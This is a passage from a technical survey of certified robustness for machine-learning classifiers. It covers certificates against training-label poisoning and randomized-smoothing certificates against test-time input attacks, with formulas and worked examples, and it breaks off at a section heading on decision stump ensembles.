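where $Q_{\text{train}}$ holds the similarities between training examples, $Q_t$ holds their similarities to the test input and $\lambda$ is the regularization parameter. The greedy algorithm applies directly, without any condition on $\lambda$. However, these weights require the full table of similarities between training examples, which the SVM with a small $C$ does not need for its predictions.

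### Several classes and costs for a named class

With more than two classes, ScaLabelCert trains one classifier per class to separate it from the rest, and predicts the class with the highest score. When $C$ is small, a class's score is the total similarity to the input of the training examples with that class's label.

To find how many label flips put a rival ahead of the winner, the certifier computes how much each flip could close the gap between their scores. Moving an example with similarity 0.5 from the winner to the rival closes the gap by 1, because the winner's score falls by 0.5 and the rival's rises by 0.5. Moving it from a third class to the rival closes the gap by 0.5. An example with negative similarity lowers the score of its class, so the attacker moves it from the rival or a third class to the winner. The certifier then adds up these reductions, largest first, until they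 close the gap.

Repeating this for every rival and taking the smallest number gives the exact certificate for the model. The same argument lets EnsembleCert ignore all classes except the winner and one rival. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the calculation takes roughly 7 million elementary steps per test image. LabelCert's exact program would have 1.5 million yes-or-no variables.

EnsembleCert also requires the number of flips that would make a base classifier vote for one particular class, which can be more than the number needed for that class to overtake the current winner. Suppose twelve training examples are equally similar to the test input, with six labelled "cat", five "dog" and one "fox". Changing three labels from "cat" to "fox" puts "fox" ahead of "cat" by four to three, but "dog" then wins with five. Making "fox" win takes four flips, two from each of the other classes.

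Mohgaonkar and colleagues do not include a proof that this problem is NP-hard, but negative similarities can make it difficult. Suppose "fox" can win only if the attacker lowers the scores of "cat" and "dog" by 7 each, using four labels with similarities of −5, −4, −3 and −2. The attacker has to assign the labels with −5 and −2 to one class and those with −4 and −3 to the other. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is a standard NP-hard problem. If all similarities were positive, the attacker would change every flipped label to "fox", and this difficulty would not arise.

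ScaLabelCert therefore computes two bounds. The lower bound is the number of flips needed to put the named class ahead of the original winner, which is 3 in the example with twelve labels. For the upper bound, the algorithm carries out an attack. It repeatedly flips the label that brings the named class closest to the current leader, updates the scores, and stops when the named class wins. This takes 4 flips in the example, so the true minimum is 3 or 4.

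### Running time and the accuracy cost of a small C

For a part with $n$ labels, the upper bounds can take on the order of $n^2$ steps to compute, compared with $n \log n$ for the lower bounds, because the algorithm searches all the labels again after every flip. On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert needs 500 pairs of lower and upper bounds per image with 50 parts and 5,000 with 500 parts. The reported times, about 5 seconds and just under 2 minutes per image respectively, include training the base classifiers and combining the results. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran everything except the kernel computation on ordinary processors and handled the parts and classes one after another. These calculations are independent, so running them in parallel would save time.

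A small $C$ could make the classifier less accurate. The condition also becomes stricter as the training set grows, because each row of the kernel has more entries to sum. If all similarities were 1, $C$ could be at most 0.02 for a part with 50 labels and 0.0002 for one with 5,000.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by varying $C$ for both single models and ensembles. Accuracy was constant at small values of $C$, as the theory predicts, and they describe it as competitive with the accuracy at larger values. On MNIST, the condition allowed values of $C$ on the order of 100, so they did not think it restrictive enough to test.

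These results may not carry over to data with many near-duplicates or classes of unequal size. An ordinary SVM can give little weight to a redundant example, but ScaLabelCert's version weights every example equally, so twenty copies of one photograph would have twenty times the influence of a single copy. If similarities are mostly positive, a class with twice as many training examples would also score about twice as high, other things being equal. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have classes of nearly equal size, so the experiments do not test the effect of class imbalance.

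### From infinite to finite width

ScaLabelCert's guarantee applies exactly to the kernel classifier, which one can run in place of a network, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues did in their main experiments. A real network has finite width, and its output may differ from the kernel classifier's. If $w$ is the width of the narrowest layer, the difference is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt{w}}\right) \quad \text{with probability} \quad 1 - \exp(-\Omega(w)).$$

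The constants in the $O$ and $\Omega$ terms do not depend on $w$. Increasing the width from 1,000 to 1 million shrinks this bound by a factor of about 16.

Certifying a real network would require subtracting the possible difference between its output and the kernel classifier's from the lead that remains after the worst attack. In the six-label example, the worst single flip leaves a sum of 0.6. If the two outputs, on the same scale, could differ by at most 0.5, the certificate for one flip would still hold. If they could differ by 0.7, the flip might change the network's prediction.

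Nobody can currently do this subtraction, because the hidden constants are unknown. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that NTK research has mostly studied how fast the difference vanishes, and they leave finding the constants as an open question. The formula therefore suggests that the certificate becomes accurate as networks get wider, but it gives no numerical guarantee for a network of any given width.

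The small $C$ that makes ScaLabelCert fast may make this problem worse. A more detailed bound by Sabanayagam and colleagues has $C$ in the denominator, so the possible error grows as $C$ shrinks. The network's output also shrinks in proportion to $C$, which leaves a smaller lead to absorb the error. But the bound also depends on how far the parameters move during training, which strong regularization may reduce, so the overall effect is unclear.

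### Bounding the parameters of a finite network

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents Abstract Gradient Training, which certifies ordinary finite networks by keeping a lower and an upper limit on each parameter throughout training. Both limits start at the parameter's initial value. For each batch, the method bounds every gradient that the attacker could cause, either by poisoning examples in the batch or through the effects of earlier poisoning. It then widens the limits to include every parameter value that the next training step could produce.

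After training, the method bounds the network's class scores over all parameters within the limits. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the method certifies the prediction.

The same procedure covers altered features as well as flipped labels. If the training algorithm limits the size of each example's gradient, the procedure also covers inserted and deleted examples. Training with the simplest form of these bounds typically took less than twice as long as normal training. But each run covers only one attack size, so finding the largest certified number of flips takes several runs.

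The main drawback is that the computed limits become too wide. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, its gradient is also $\theta$, and the step size is 0.1. Each training step then multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9. If poisoning could have put $\theta$ anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the true range after one step is 0.81 to 0.99. A method that bounds the parameter and its gradient separately has to combine the lowest parameter with the largest gradient, and the highest parameter with the smallest gradient, which gives a range of 0.79 to 1.01. After ten steps, the true range is 0.07 wide and the computed range is 0.52.

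The bounds are even looser for models with many parameters, because the method assumes that the attacker poisons the examples that affect each parameter most, although no single attack could do this for all parameters at once. The method also allows the full number of poisoned examples in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get meaningful guarantees. Label flips loosen the bounds especially. In a small two-class example, 5 flipped labels widened them about as much as 200 slightly altered inputs.

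The method works better when training changes only part of a network. Sosnin and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network that detects abnormal retinal scans, adding images of a disease it had not seen. The guaranteed accuracy did not fall to that of the network before retraining until about 600 images in each batch of 6,000 were potentially mislabelled.

On MNIST, Abstract Gradient Training never certified more than Levine and Feizi's partition ensemble, which used 3,000 base classifiers. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training with ScaLabelCert on CIFAR-10, using the same image features, and ScaLabelCert had higher certified accuracy at every setting they tried. Differences between the models may account for part of the gap, because Abstract Gradient Training certified a finite linear layer after two passes through the data, while ScaLabelCert certified an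 infinitely wide network.

*MIBP-Cert* (2024) later reduced the slack by using mixed-integer programming to compute exact bounds for each training step, which takes more computation. In the one-parameter example, it would find the true range of 0.81 to 0.99. With many parameters, some slack remains because the method simplifies the set of possible parameters between steps. Keeping the exact set throughout training would take too much computation.

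*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) encodes the entire training process of a small model in one mixed-integer program. Solving it gives both the strongest possible attack and the exact guarantee. The paper describes its algorithm as the first that is sound and complete for training-time attacks. The earlier LabelCert was also exact, but only for label flips and infinitely wide networks, whereas the 2026 method follows the actual gradient steps of a finite model.

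*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the parameter-bounding approach to how much removing training examples changes a model and how much the model reveals about any one example. It also suggests combining parameter bounds with partition voting, as Ooi's thesis and EnsembleCert do. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite white-box poisoning certificates for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, but these do not extend to neural networks.

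### Smoothing over training labels

One can add noise to a training procedure instead of analysing it as given. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) defines a classifier that flips each training label with probability $q$, trains on the result and predicts the class of the test input. The smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction over these random flips.

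The guarantee depends on how similar the noisy labels would look with and without an attack. With two classes, if a share $p$ of the noisy training runs gives the winning class, the prediction is safe against $r$ flips as long as

$$r \;\le\; \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\!\big(\frac{q}{1-q}\big)}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, this certifies no flips at $q = 0.1$ and four at $q = 0.3$. For a given $p$, more noise certifies more flips because it hides the attacker's flips better, but it also tends to lower $p$. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote share but takes longer to prepare.

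The formula holds for any training algorithm, so it is a black-box certificate, but it requires a value for $p$. Estimating $p$ by sampling would mean training thousands of models from scratch, which *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) calls "wildly intractable". Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear model with a squared-error loss, on top of features learned without the potentially poisoned labels. The model's output is a weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$ of labels that are 0 or 1, and the weights do not depend on the labels, so a new set of labels requires only a new sum.

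This structure also removes the need for sampling. The output is a sum of independent random terms, so a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that it falls on the wrong side of one half:

$$P\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i y_i \le \tfrac12\Big) \;\le\; \min_{t>0}\; e^{t/2} \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\alpha_i y_i}\big].$$

Finding the best $t$ is a quick calculation with one unknown. The resulting certificate is deterministic, unlike those from randomized smoothing with sampled votes.

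Besides saving time, the Chernoff bound makes it possible to certify flips that sampling could not. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a noise level of $q = 0.0001$ to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, with 1,800 training images. Their formula certifies 23 flips at this level only if the losing class wins fewer than one in $10^{184}$ noisy runs, which no practical amount of sampling could establish. Even if 100,000 sampled runs all agreed, the formula would not certify a single flip at 99.9% confidence.

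The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test images. Without the defence, attacks with at most 23 flips succeeded on more than 99% of them. On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues certified half of the test images against 175 flips, and certified accuracy stayed above 10%, the rate expected from guessing, for up to 427 flips.

The weights that make this method computationally feasible are the same ones ScaLabelCert uses for kernel regression when the kernel is the dot product of the features. A certifier could therefore leave out the noise and use the greedy algorithm to find exactly how many label flips the original linear model withstands. That number may be larger or smaller than the smoothed classifier's certificate, because the classifiers differ, but it would have no slack from the smoothing formula or the Chernoff bound.

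### One model trained on all the data

Because ScaLabelCert is fast, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could also certify a single model trained on a whole dataset. Across several datasets and kinds of model, including smoothed linear classifiers, they found that the single model had significantly higher certified accuracy than a partition ensemble built from the same kind of base classifier. On CIFAR-10, some test predictions were still correct and certified at 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training labels.

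With a small $C$, a single SVM adds up all the weighted labels directly, while the ensemble first picks a winner in each part. The loss from splitting is the same as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's argument about nearest-neighbour models.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues contrast the 1,000 flips with Levine and Feizi's ensemble, which certified no CIFAR-10 image beyond 500 flips. With 1,000 parts, 500 is the most that a certificate based only on votes can reach. An advantage against such large attacks is little evidence of an advantage against smaller ones.

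Partitioning can still make the computation manageable. Kernel regression on all of CIFAR-10 requires a table of 2.5 billion similarities, and finding the weights by standard methods takes on the order of $10^{14}$ steps. Splitting the data into ten parts reduces the total table size to 250 million entries and the number of steps by a factor of about 100. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran kernel regression without partitioning only on the much smaller task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s.

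## Randomized smoothing: what can be certified from output probabilities

An attacker who cannot touch the training data can still alter the input at test time. The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, comes with a certificate against such attacks. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in each coordinate. If the base classifier names the winning class with probability $p$, the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

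$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

This formula certifies nothing if $p$ is one half or less. A certifier who also has an upper limit $p_B$ on the probability of every other class can use

$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

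Using the rivals' votes as well as the winner's certifies a radius of 0.29 at $\sigma = 0.5$ when the winner has 45% of the votes and no rival has more than 10%. But the certifier must then bound many probabilities at once, and on ImageNet the permitted chance of error has to cover 1,000 classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) groups the rarely named classes, which typically leaves only three to five probabilities to bound. The grouping needs no extra queries and no access to the network's internals.

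As with label noise, a larger $\sigma$ raises the radius for the same $p$ but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with $\sigma = 1.00$ had a certified accuracy of 12% at a distance of 3.0, the highest they found at that distance. It classified only 44% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 67% for their classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. Smoothing over training labels avoided sampling by using linear models, and ensembles of decision stumps avoid it too, but nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which caps the radius at $3.8\sigma$. Getting the same answer on a million copies would raise the cap only to $4.35\sigma$. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds.

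### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

When an attacker moves the input $x$ by $\delta$, the noisy copies centre on $x + \delta$ instead of $x$. A copy at offset $z$ from the original input becomes more or less likely by the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta \cdot z}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ reaches in the direction of the attack. Before the attack, a share $1-p$ of the copies gets a wrong answer. These wrong answers do the most damage if they lie where the factor is largest, and that region is everything beyond a flat plane perpendicular to $\delta$.

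The region contains a share $1-p$ of the original copies, so the plane must be at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. After the attack, the winning class's share is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$. This falls to one half when $\|\delta\|$ equals the distance from $x$ to the plane, so $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

A linear base classifier has this kind of boundary. Smoothing does not change its predictions, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. A certifier who knows only $p$ cannot rule out a linear classifier, so no formula based on $p$ alone can certify a larger radius.

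A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so the certificate can be far too low. Suppose a base classifier labels every image within a certain distance of $x$ "cat" and every image farther away "dog", and 99% of the noisy copies fall inside this ball. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certificate is again 1.16. But for images with 3,072 coordinates, as in CIFAR-10, the smoothed prediction stays the same under every attack up to a distance of about 6.8. In so many dimensions, almost all of the noise is perpendicular to any given attack, so a shift of 1.16 hardly changes the noisy copies' distance from the centre of the ball.

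### Perfect and noise-based certificates

Ettedgui and colleagues give this gap a precise definition. Let $p(x, h)$ be the winner's share of the votes at $x$ when the base classifier is $h$. The perfect certificate for attacks up to size $\epsilon$ is the lowest share that any attack can really cause:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} p(x+\delta,\, h).$$

A noise-based certificate, $\mathrm{NC}$, takes this minimum over every classifier that fits the measured vote shares, not just over $h$. The vote shares are measured under each noise distribution in a list $\mathcal{Q}$. Cohen and colleagues' certificate is the case in which $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the smoothing noise. The underestimation is $\mathrm{PC} - \mathrm{NC}$, which lies between 0 and 1. For the ball-shaped "cat" region and an attack of size 3, $\mathrm{PC}$ is about 97% and $\mathrm{NC}$ is about 0.01%.

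Ettedgui and colleagues prove that the underestimation can approach 1 as the dimension grows. Their theorem assumes that the noise is uniform over a ball of radius $r$ around the input $x$, and that the base classifier's wrong answers fill a cone with its tip at $x$. The underestimation is larger for narrower cones. They obtain the same result for a wedge between two planes.

In the extreme case the cone shrinks to a line, so the base classifier is right practically everywhere and the perfect certificate is 100%. For an attack half as long as the noise radius, the noise-based certificate is 69% in 2 dimensions, 41% in 10 and 1% in 100. It therefore fails to certify the prediction in 10 dimensions, although no attack could succeed. The certificate uses no information from outside the original ball, so it must count every answer there as wrong. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies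 near its surface, so even a modest shift moves most of the noisy copies outside the original ball.

This extreme case does not apply to Gaussian noise, which reaches every point in space, so a Gaussian certificate would be unlimited if $p$ were exactly 1. The theorem therefore does not show how much Cohen and colleagues' certificate loses on real networks, though the ball example shows that large losses are possible there too.

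Ettedgui and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 whether the single-noise certificate is too low. If the certificate is as good as possible for uniform noise, the winner's share must fall as the noise ball widens, so a rising share means the certificate is too low. They widened the noise by 0.05 for three networks trained with uniform noise of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The winner's share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

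That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test counts every rise, however small, and does not measure how much radius the certificate loses. Where the share barely changes, sampling error alone would make it appear to rise about half the time. The test can also miss cases, because a falling share does not prove that the certificate is good.

### Recovering the perfect certificate with more noise

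Ettedgui and colleagues prove that enough kinds of noise recover the perfect certificate by dividing the space around the input into a grid of small cells and probing the base classifier with uniform noise inside each one. If the classifier always predicts the winning class in a cell, the certifier can count the whole cell as safe. As the cells shrink, the safe cells fill the true decision region and the certificate approaches the perfect one.

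The method needs only queries, but dividing each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image into just two intervals gives $2^{3072}$ cells, a 925-digit number.

Prior knowledge of the boundary can greatly reduce this number. If the certifier knows that the wrong answers fill a cone with its tip at $x$, it only needs the cone's angle, which two uniform noise distributions of different radii determine exactly. If the tip lies elsewhere on a known axis, the certifier can find its distance by widening the noise until the first wrong answers appear. Ettedgui and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that a limited number of noise distributions might also be enough for networks with ReLU activations, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces. Queries alone cannot establish that a boundary has one of these shapes, so the certifier must already know something about the base classifier's structure.

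Even with few noise distributions, the certifier must find the worst classifier that fits all the measurements. This classifier's general form is known except for one constant per distribution, and fitting these constants is a hard optimisation problem. With $n$ uniform distributions, there are at most $2^n$ candidates to check. Ettedgui and colleagues left an implementation for real networks to future research.

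### Double sampling

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical method that measures the probability of the base classifier predicting the correct class under two noise distributions. This probability is $P_A$ under the smoothing noise $\mathcal{P}$ and $Q_A$ under a second distribution $\mathcal{Q}$, which is typically $\mathcal{P}$ restricted to vectors no longer than some limit $T$. The method needs only the base classifier's predictions, without access to its internals.

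For an attack $\delta$, the guaranteed share of votes is the solution of

$$\min_{f} \; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{P}}[f(\varepsilon+\delta)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{P}}[f] = P_A, \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{Q}}[f] = Q_A, \quad 0 \le f \le 1,$$

where $f(\varepsilon)$ stands for the base classifier's vote for the correct class at $x + \varepsilon$. This problem has infinitely many unknowns, one for each point in space, but an equivalent dual problem has only two. A program can find both by binary search, and then repeats the calculation for different attack sizes until it finds the largest safe one.

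In the ball example, suppose the certifier limits the second noise distribution to the "cat" ball and can measure both probabilities exactly. Every copy inside the ball is classified as "cat", so $Q_A = 1$. The ball also contains 99% of the original noise, which accounts for all of $P_A$, so everything outside the ball must be "dog". The certificate therefore rises from 1.16 to the true radius of 6.8. Li and colleagues prove that for two classes the certificate is always exact if the second distribution covers precisely the region where the base classifier predicts one of the classes. Finding such a distribution for a neural network is difficult.

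Their main theorem makes a weaker assumption, which they call concentration. It requires the base classifier to make no mistakes on the shortest noise vectors, up to a length that covers a fixed share of all Gaussian noise, such as half. In sufficiently high dimension $d$, double sampling can then certify a radius of at least

$$0.02\,\sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

For ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 coordinates, this is 3.9 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

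Growth with $\sqrt{d}$ matters because changing every pixel by a fixed small amount moves an image an ℓ2 distance proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. The radius of an ordinary certificate grows with image size only if $p$ or $\sigma$ does. Cohen and colleagues point out that $\sigma$ can increase, because a larger image stays recognisable under more noise.

The theorem also requires smoothing with a generalized Gaussian that produces short vectors more often than an ordinary Gaussian does. Li and colleagues show that, under the concentration assumption, no certificate can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ without such noise. The ball example is consistent with this, since its true radius under ordinary Gaussian noise grows only with the fourth root of the dimension.

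Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may satisfy the concentration assumption on a significant share of images. But no finite sample can prove that mistakes never occur. Even 50,000 correct answers in a row show only that the error rate is below about one in 6,600, at the confidence level they used. In their simulations, this small uncertainty quickly suppressed the growth of the certified radius with dimension, although double sampling still certified larger radii than the ordinary method.

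The table shows certified accuracy in percent for networks trained with added noise. Both methods used 100,000 noisy copies per image. Double sampling divided these equally between its two distributions.

| Dataset | Distance | One probability | Double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 88.4 | 89.8 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 25.5 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 18.9 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
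| ImageNet | 1.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 13.7 | 18.7 |

These gains require no extra queries, but both columns use generalized Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues report that ordinary Gaussian noise, with the best training methods and only one probability, gave similar or slightly higher certified accuracy. So double sampling improved the certificate for a given classifier but did not beat the best smoothed classifiers of the time. Li and colleagues think training designed for the new certificate could change this, since existing methods suit the old one better.

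### The gradient of the vote share

Another useful fact is how quickly the winner's vote share changes as the input moves. Among all base classifiers with a given $p$, one with a flat boundary produces the steepest possible change:

$$\|\nabla p\| = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. If the measured gradient is smaller than this, the base classifier cannot be the worst case behind the ordinary certificate.

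*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derives the worst case that remains, in which the input lies between two parallel planes and the wrong answers lie beyond them. When the gradient is zero, the planes are equally far from the input, and half of the wrong answers lie beyond each. With $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.8$, knowing that the gradient is zero raises the certified radius from 0.84 to 1.27.

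The improvement is smaller when the vote is more lopsided. The ball example has a gradient of zero by symmetry, yet the certificate rises only from 1.16 to 1.29, when the true radius is 6.8. A zero gradient shows only that the wrong answers balance out, which can happen with two opposite regions that don't surround the input. Levine and colleagues proved that their certificate is the best possible from the vote share and gradient alone, so they describe the small gains as a fundamental negative result.

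Estimating the gradient requires many queries but no access to internals. It equals the average of the noise vectors that lead to the winning class, each counted as zero if it leads to another class, divided by $\sigma^2$:

$$\nabla p(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) calculates that a useful estimate of the whole vector would take about 10 billion queries per image on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. The certificate needs only the vector's length, which is easier to estimate. The number of queries still grows in proportion to the dimension with Levine and colleagues' estimator, but only in proportion to its square root with Mohapatra and colleagues' estimator. Levine and colleagues tested their estimator on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels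 and saw no significant gains below 10 million queries per image.

Access to the network's internals does not solve this problem. A certifier could use back-propagation to compute the base network's gradient at each noisy copy, then average the results, but the network may be almost flat except in rare, very steep places that the samples miss. Suppose one component of the gradient is $2N$ with probability $1/(2N)$ and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1, but $N$ samples will all be 0 about 61% of the time. A reliable estimate would require a limit on how steep the network can be. If the base classifier casts whole votes, its output jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no usable gradient.

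Levine and colleagues also devised dipole smoothing, which takes less computation and queries the base classifier at $x + \varepsilon$ and $x - \varepsilon$ for each noise vector. If both predictions are wrong, the two errors lie on opposite sides of the input, and a perturbation cannot move the input towards both. The number of queries does not depend on the dimension. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, dipole smoothing modestly improved the certificates, mainly for images with small certified radii and most clearly with a million queries per image. Large radii sometimes shrank slightly because paired queries give fewer independent samples.

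### Limiting how fast the base network can change

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a function can change. If a network's scores change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a large lead for the winning class cannot disappear within a short distance. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the usual certificate, a radius of at least the lead divided by $\sqrt{2}L$. This certificate works without smoothing, but proving a value for $L$ requires the network's weights.

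*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to be certifiable, describes how smoothing imposes a bound of this kind on its own. Whatever the base classifier, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. The winner keeps its majority until $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ falls to 0, which takes a distance of at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, Cohen and colleagues' radius. Knowing $L$ for the base network can therefore help only if it improves on the bound that the noise already provides.

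Delattre and colleagues combine the two bounds. Their smoothed classifier averages scores between 0 and 1 instead of whole votes, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no Lipschitz bound. With a bound of $L$, the worst-case score can no longer drop from 1 to 0 at a plane and has to slope down over a distance of at least $1/L$. Following this worst case to the point where the winner's average score reaches one half gives a radius $R$ that solves

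$$p = L \int_{R-\frac{1}{2L}}^{R+\frac{1}{2L}} \Phi\!\Big(\frac{s}{\sigma}\Big)\, ds.$$

At $\sigma = 0.12$ and $p = 0.8$, a slope bound of $L = 4$ raises the radius by 18%, from 0.101 to 0.119. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the same bound adds only about 1%, because the noise already blurs the boundary far more than the limited slope does.

The main difficulty is proving a small enough $L$. Multiplying the bounds of a network's layers gives a valid but usually very loose bound for the whole network. For an ordinary image classifier, a ResNet-110 trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, Delattre and colleagues obtained a product of nearly 10 billion, while a search for the steepest change near individual images found about 19. Even a proven bound of 19 would increase the radius in the example above by less than 1%. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz bound, the product was 6 and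 the search found 4.8. A bound of 6 would add about 8% to the radius, though such a network can also be certified without smoothing.

Delattre and colleagues' experiments do not establish larger guarantees for real networks, because they used estimates from the search, which may miss the steepest places. The search also covered only distances up to 0.15 from each image. Noise with $\sigma = 0.12$ moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 6.7, so a certificate would need a bound that holds much farther out. Delattre and colleagues present the results as an explanation of why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates suggest.

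### Certifying with a limited number of queries

All the output-based methods above certify a smoothed classifier. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* instead considers a third-party certifier that must assess a predictor as it is, using a limited number of queries. It draws examples from the user's data and tries to estimate, to any desired accuracy, how often the predictor is wrong or changes its answer within the permitted distance.

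What can be certified depends on the information available about the predictor and on the distance measure. Suppose the predictor divides a plane into two classes with a straight line, and distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the two coordinates. The permitted changes then form a diamond around the input, and querying its four corners is enough. A line that cuts into the diamond must separate at least one corner from the centre, so if all four corners have the same label as the input, the whole diamond does.

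If the permitted changes form a disc, no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can always cut off a thin sliver of the disc that contains none of the queried points. A finite number is enough if the certifier may treat an input as vulnerable when the nearest change of label lies slightly outside the disc. The certifier can then query the corners of a polygon that surrounds the disc. With a tolerance $\gamma$ of 1% of the radius, 23 corners are enough, and the number grows only as $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ as $\gamma$ shrinks.

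Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner call such a set of points a witness set because its labels determine whether the input is vulnerable. The certifier doesn't use the predictor's parameters, but it relies on the predictor's boundary being a straight line, so in the terms used for ensembles this is a gray-box certificate.

Some very simple predictors have no finite witness set, even with a tolerance. One example labels a single unknown point 1 and every other point 0. However many points the certifier queries, the exceptional point may be elsewhere in the disc. Smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the predictor. Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing on any single point, so the smoothed predictor outputs 0 everywhere and no attack can change its output, although the original predictor remains vulnerable.

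## Ensembles of decision stumps and trees

A decision stump compares one feature of the input with a threshold. It returns one score if the feature is at or below the threshold and another if it is above. A decision tree makes a series of such comparisons, with each one determined by the earlier results, and returns the score of the leaf that the input reaches. An additive ensemble sums the scores of many stumps or trees. With two classes, it predicts one if the total exceeds a cutoff and the other otherwise.

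Randomized smoothing has to estimate a neural network's vote share from samples. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) calculate a stump ensemble's vote share exactly from its thresholds and scores. They smooth the ensemble as a whole, so it casts one vote for each noisy copy of the input, as the network does.

### Computing the vote share

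The method first groups the stumps by feature. All the stumps that test the same feature add up to a function of that feature alone, which is constant between thresholds. If the noise is independent across features, the outputs of these functions are independent too. A program can then compute the distribution of their sum by adding one feature at a time.

Suppose an ensemble has three stumps. The first gives 1 point if feature 1 is above 0, the second gives 2 points if feature 1 is above 2, and the third gives 2 points if feature 2 is above 0. The ensemble predicts "cat" if the total is at least 3. Both input features equal 1, and the noise is Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$.

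Feature 1 is at or below 0 in 16% of the noisy copies, between 0 and 2 in 68%, and above 2 in 16%, so it contributes 0, 1 or 3 points, respectively, with these probabilities. Feature 2 contributes 0 points in 16% of the copies and 2 points in 84%.

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After feature 1 | 16% | 68% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| After feature 2 | 2.6% | 10.9% | 13.4% | 59.7% | 13.4% |

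A total of 3 can come from 1 point for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2, with probability 0.68 × 0.84, or from 3 points for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, with probability 0.16 × 0.16. Together, these probabilities add up to 59.7%. Another 13.4% of copies score 5, so "cat" has a vote share of 73.1%, for which Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a certified radius of 0.62.

In general, let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that noise puts feature $i$ in its $j$-th interval, and $s_{ij}$ the points it scores there. The probability of a total $t$ after $i$ features is

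$$P_i(t) = \sum_j q_{ij}\, P_{i-1}(t - s_{ij}), \qquad P_0(0) = 1.$$

With arbitrary scores, the number of possible totals could grow exponentially with the number of features. Horváth and colleagues therefore round each stump's scores to a grid, typically of 100 steps, which limits an ensemble of $M$ stumps to about $100M$ totals. They use this rounded ensemble, and the vote share is exact for it. Certifying about 2,000 images of handwritten 2s and 6s with more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds in total.

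### What exact vote shares add

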